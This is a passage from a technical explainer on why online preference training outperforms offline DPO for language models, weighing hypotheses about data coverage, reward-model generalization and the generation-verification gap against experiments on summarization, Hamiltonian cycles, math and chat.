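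The information argument shows that fresh samples from the policy reveal nothing new about human preferences if the feedback on them comes from a reward model trained on the old labels. Under that condition, new information about preferences can't be why feedback on what the policy writes now would be worth more than feedback on old text. Swamy and colleagues did not test this hypothesis in a separate experiment. Fresh samples may still help with computation, since nobody can run value iteration on a language model.

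**Offline methods control drift less well.** This is Song and colleagues' account, and Swamy and colleagues call it "certainly a contributing factor". They give four reasons why it can't be the whole story:

- HyPO still trails full online methods, despite its reverse KL penalty.
- SimPO, an offline method that Meng and colleagues published in 2024, does well on several benchmarks with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy.
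- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying near the reference policy hardly matters, as Choudhury and Sodhi found in 2024 when they trained language-model agents.
- Offline and online DPO used the same penalty in the main experiment, and the gap remained.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Song and colleagues objected to which responses DPO's penalty applies to, not to its formula, and offline and online DPO differ in exactly those responses. The HyPO result is better evidence because HyPO's penalty does apply to fresh samples.

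**Online training may be an easier optimization problem.** Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that offline methods have extra local minima to escape. But they compared DPO with PPO, whereas here both online and offline training use the DPO loss on the same number of pairs, so it isn't clear why one should be easier. A subtler version of the hypothesis is that redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added the prompts from the SFT dataset to online DPO, which nearly tripled its training data. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

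More redundant samples evidently don't help at this point. This result counts against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because the first 93,000 prompts may already have supplied all the computational benefit there was.

**Reward models may benefit from varied data in a way that policies do not.** The best public reward models learn from a wide range of data, and the TL;DR comparisons involve summaries from many different models. To test this explanation, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which both summaries in every pair came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winner. If variety were the cause of the online advantage, that advantage should shrink on the narrower dataset.

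Offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons on this data, and a round of online DPO afterward raised that to 65.2%. This 8.4-point gain is close to the 9.6 points in the main experiment, so variety in the data is not necessary for the effect. But this experiment had no two-pass run to separate the benefit of online data from that of more training. In the main experiment, a second pass added 2.5 points.

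Online DPO from the SFT model did much worse in this test, reaching 58.8%, and its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods now train on the SFT model's summaries, labeled by the reward model in one case and by GPT-4o in the other. The smaller lead also suggests that some of the original lead came from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models', which is closer to the coverage account than to Swamy and colleagues' own.

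Swamy and colleagues accept that the broader-data explanation is true of some problems. In the earlier version, they give the example of a maze. A reward model can be learned from some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each preferred to anything else, but learning the policy directly requires data that shows which way to turn in every cell.

**Reward models generalize better to new responses.** Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that online methods gain most when the highest-scoring responses lie outside the preference data. This gain requires the reward model to remain reliable on those responses. Lin and colleagues found in the same year that DPO's implicit reward model generalizes less well than an ordinary one. The two models differ in two ways, because DPO's reward is local and depends on a reference policy. To separate these effects, Swamy and colleagues also trained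 a local reward model with no reference policy. The table gives the likelihood of the recorded human choices on held-out comparisons, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |

They then ran a best-of-N test of the same reward models on summaries unlike those in the human data. A policy writes N summaries, the reward model picks one, and GPT-4o compares it with the human-written summary. A larger N exposes the reward model to a wider range of text. At higher N, up to 25, the global model performed best, the local one came second and DPO's implicit reward came last. This ranking held at both model sizes and for summaries from both the SFT and DPO policies. Even so, a DPO policy could improve its output by using its implicit reward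 to pick among its own samples.

The global reward models were trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two, so the comparison was not quite equal. Swamy and colleagues had found that a low learning rate made DPO produce better policies, but it may not produce the best reward models. The likelihoods also depend on confidence, so a model that ranks responses well but with little confidence can score close to 0.5. Best-of-N avoids the confidence problem because it depends only on the ranking, but it doesn't remove the difference in learning rate.

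Swamy and colleagues' own results support this fifth explanation, but they object that it "merely kicks the can down the road". The global models also did better on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. All three kinds of reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same labels, and better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't explain why one kind did better on responses like those in the training data.

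## The case that reward models are easier to learn than policies

Swamy and colleagues think the ordinary reward model did better because it had less to learn. It only has to judge a finished summary, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from a policy that writes one. Their hypothesis, the sixth in the paper, runs as follows:

1. On many tasks, a function that judges responses is simpler than a policy that produces good ones. This is the generation-verification gap.
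2. Neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both.
3. Training a reward model on preference data therefore tends to produce a relatively simple one.
4. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that simple reward model. Two-stage training thus chooses among fewer policies than DPO does, and needs less data to choose well.

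When Ng and Russell argued in 2000 for learning rewards instead of policies, they implicitly assumed that there were far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. Developers of language models usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so that assumption fails. Under classical learning theory, both would then need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues therefore have to rely on evidence that trained networks favor simple functions. They list several possible causes, such as a bias in gradient descent toward solutions with small weights, but do not commit to one.

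They also point to P versus NP. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. This is only an analogy for the claim about judging and generating. P versus NP concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and it doesn't imply that summarizing a Reddit post is such a problem.

### Searching a smaller set of policies

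Swamy and colleagues describe the difference in terms of proper and improper learning, which go back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A proper learner must choose from the class known to contain the right answer, while an improper learner may choose from a larger class. Improper learning sometimes takes less computation but can require more data, because a larger class contains more wrong answers that happen to fit the examples.

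Suppose people judge summaries only by how many key facts they contain, and a summary with one extra fact wins 75% of the time. A simple reward model gives each fact w points, so all the comparisons help to estimate one number, and fitting the model gives w = ln 3. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 and an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy then makes each summary's probability proportional to 3 raised to its number of facts.

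Unrestricted direct fitting can set each summary's probability separately. If a three-fact summary appears in the data once and loses to a two-fact one, which should happen a quarter of the time, direct fitting can match that label by making the three-fact summary almost impossible. Direct fitting restricted to policies of the form "c raised to the number of facts" would find c = 3, the same policy as RLHF.

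Swamy and colleagues proved more generally that, for any subset of reward models, RLHF and restricted direct fitting produce the same policies. RLHF finds the reward model in the subset that best fits the labels, then finds that model's optimal policy. Restricted direct fitting considers only policies that are optimal for some reward model in the subset, and picks the one whose log-probabilities best fit the labels.

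The proof is by contradiction. As in the equivalence theorem, an optimal policy's log-probabilities predict the same preferences as its reward. If some restricted policy fit the labels better than RLHF's policy, its reward would also fit them better than the reward RLHF learned, which was already the best fit in the subset. The language model must be able to represent the optimal policy for every reward in the subset, a weaker condition than the full match between reward models and policies that the equivalence theorem requires.

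The theorem applies to any subset, simple or not. It shows what would follow if reward-model training stayed among simple functions, but the claims that training does so and that this saves data depend on experiments.

### Why an implicit reward does not avoid the problem

DPO's policy also defines a reward, so it may seem that DPO could find the simple reward too. Swamy and colleagues answer that this implicit reward behaves more like a Q-function, as Rafailov and colleagues observed in 2024. A Q-function gives the value of choosing a particular next token, taking into account everything that could follow. With entropy, β = 1 and no reference policy, it is

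Q(s, a) = ln Σ exp(r(y)), summed over every complete response y that begins with the text s and the token a

and the best policy chooses token a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

For example, suppose a summary can open with "My" or "The", and each opening has ten possible continuations. Five of the summaries that begin with "My" are good, but only one that begins with "The" is. Good summaries have a reward of 3 and the rest have a reward of 0. A reward model only needs to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The policy needs the right probability for the first word, which depends on all twenty summaries. The Q-values are ln(5e³ + 5), or 4.7, for "My" and ln(e³ + 9), or 3.4, for "The", so the policy should open with "My" 78% of the time.

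The one-to-one correspondence between rewards and policies does not make them equally easy to learn. Turning a Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalization, but getting either one from a reward requires reinforcement learning or an equivalent calculation. DPO adjusts next-token scores, which are Q-values up to a constant, so it has to learn the Q-function directly from the labels, even though that function is more complicated than the reward.

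*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves this for two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but DPO's target also includes the value of what may come next, which depends on the reference policy and can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k · ln(d)/n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n once n exceeds roughly d². For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the two numerators are about 69 and 1,000.

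The faster rate requires a method that searches explicitly for a small set of relevant features, which is generally too slow at scale. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error no lower than DPO's limit at those sample sizes. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. The paper's experiment, which is closer to practice, tests an ordinary reward model against DPO's implicit one on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. As the data shrank, the ordinary model outperformed the implicit one, as the hypothesis predicts.

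### Three tests on summaries

Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They repeated the best-of-N test with reward models of different sizes. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as one the size of the policy. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no visible improvement, although a larger policy did. In 2022, OpenAI similarly trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

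This shows that a small network is enough to judge these summaries, but not that the function it learned is simple, because 1.4 billion parameters can represent a very complicated one.

The other two tests check the prediction that online DPO should no longer improve on offline DPO if judging is as hard as generating. The table compares those tests with the main experiment, and all of them use 1.4-billion-parameter models.

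| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Online DPO, starting from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate (%) | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Two-word summaries, win rate (%) | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The two-word test simplifies the policy. If a response were a single token, its reward would determine its probability, with no later tokens to plan for. Swamy and colleagues approximated this by cutting the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and the reference summaries, chose the winner of each pair, and judged the results. With 6,000 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the gain of 1.3 points may be noise.

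The ROUGE-L test uses a more complicated reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model cannot see. To score summaries exactly, a reward model would have to memorize every reference, and it could then produce a perfect summary by copying the reference. Online DPO did not raise the score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358, so improvement was still possible.

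Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. For online DPO, Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a token that is normally twice as probable as another about 1,000 times as probable. The 25 samples of a five-token response may therefore be nearly identical, so the reward model has little to choose between, while a 53-token response has more places to vary.

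In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, ranked by the true metric. Offline DPO therefore trained on data much like what online DPO usually gets. A reward model without access to the references may also have predicted the scores badly, and almost any theory would then predict no improvement. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* offers another interpretation, that the small policy could not represent the best policy, in which case online DPO may not help.

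The evidence is also narrow. Both tests use one small model on variants of a single task, and GPT-4o supplied the labels and the verdicts for the two-word summaries. Most importantly, Swamy and colleagues inferred the complexity of the reward and the policy from the design of each task rather than measuring it. They suggest that interpretability methods might measure it more precisely. Damek Davis, an optimization researcher, also hedges in his notes on the paper, writing that the gap is "presumed to be small" in these tests and that the results are "interpreted as supporting" the hypothesis.

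Another experiment shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. With unlimited data, DPO should also learn the best policy, and online training should lose its advantage. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained models with both methods on different fractions of the preference data and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. A shrinking gap would have been compatible with the hypothesis, but they argue that a steady one is too, because reward models may become more complicated as data grows while remaining simpler than their optimal policies.

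### A judge that cannot generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to generate. They prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its policy's chance of giving a correct response rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the implicit reward model can rank the responses perfectly while its policy solves the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

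They then trained both kinds of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model classified 99.3% of new examples correctly, and the ordinary one 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit model produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

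This is strong evidence against a general rule that a generation-verification gap makes implicit rewards harder to learn, but it may not be conclusive for summaries. When correct answers are extremely rare, most half-written answers have almost the same value, so the Q-function is nearly flat until the answer is almost complete. An SFT model often writes a decent summary, so its early choices matter more. Razin and colleagues also compared only judges and did not test whether reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model would produce a better policy than DPO.

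Swamy and colleagues do not address this objection in their ICLR submission, though the Q-function argument comes closest to a reply. They answer a different paper by Razin and colleagues, on how the spread of a reward model's scores affects training. Online DPO uses only the ranking of responses, so the spread of scores can't explain Swamy and colleagues' results.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so raising the reward of one usually raises the reward of the others. An implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens, and making one token more likely makes its alternatives less likely. Training a model to prefer "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower the reward of "Absolutely".

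To test this, they trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both kinds were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

The effect was milder on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, in tests of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit ones on held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. On math and code, which differed from the training data in subject, implicit reward models did as well or better. The complexity explanation doesn't easily account for this, since one might expect a reward model that had learned a simpler rule to do better there too.

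Sensitivity to wording would also explain why ordinary reward models did better on held-out summary comparisons, which resemble the training data in content but use different words. It might even explain the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L depends on exact words. The supporting theory is also limited, because its proof that implicit models fail on unseen tokens assumes one-token responses and fixed internal representations. Both explanations could be partly right.

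### Fresh samples and longer tasks

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of fresh samples from that of the reward model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on chat requests, where a fixed reward model scored the responses. Offline DPO used responses generated by the starting model before training. Online DPO used responses from the latest model at every step, and semi-online DPO used responses from a copy of the model that was updated every ten steps. The team also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses.

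| Method | Math500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 |

The method Lanchantin and colleagues call offline DPO is close to the one Swamy and colleagues call online DPO, since both use one batch of the starting model's own responses, labeled automatically. The improvement from offline to online in this table is therefore an additional benefit that the experiments in *All Roads* did not measure. It can't come from the ease of learning a reward model, because every method on each task used the same reward model or checker. One possible explanation is that training on a single batch moves the policy only part of the way to the reward model's optimum, whereas the theorem about simple reward models assumes that reinforcement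 learning reaches it.

Swamy and colleagues also predict that the advantage of online training should grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, work by software agents or robotics. The evidence so far is indirect. Math problems usually take more reasoning steps than chat requests, yet Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap of 5 points on math and 22 on chat. The two benchmarks have different scales and the tasks had different sources of reward, so this doesn't refute the prediction. REFUEL's larger advantage over DPO in later turns of a conversation is consistent with it, but REFUEL also changed the algorithm and the training data. A direct test would gradually lengthen one task while keeping the models and the amount of preference data fixed. The two-word experiment comes closest, but it only shortened the task.

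### Feedback that adds new information

Bagnell's later work on language models uses a different kind of feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies training with written critiques. Its first author is Yuda Song, who also led the paper on coverage, and Bagnell is the sixth of eight authors.

Labels from a fixed reward model add no new information, but a critic who reads a new response can, for example by pointing out where a proof goes wrong or which instruction the response ignored. The critic has to know something extra, because one trained only on the same comparisons, from the same starting model, would add nothing new.

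A program that checks answers against a known solution also adds information, but only one bit per response. Training on these pass-or-fail results differs from the setting of the equivalence theorem. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail results does not maximize the likelihood of correct responses.

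Critiques are usually unavailable once people use the model, so the 2026 paper by Song and colleagues aims to improve the first answer. In their self-distillation method, the model answers, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that revision from the original prompt alone. This resembles DAgger, except that the model itself writes the correction, using the critique.

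The method weights each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. The usual choice, subtracting the average reward of the revisions, fails when critiques work well. If each revision is correct 95% of the time, all eight revisions in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time. Each reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. If 30% of first answers are correct, subtracting their average reward instead gives every correct revision a weight of 0.7.

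A second method trains the model to predict the critique, which gives it a detailed training signal even when its answer is wrong. This training also lets the model criticize and revise its own answers when no outside critic is available. Both methods outperformed ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition math and creative writing. Standard multi-turn training, which rewards both attempts, improved the revisions but had little effect on the first answers.
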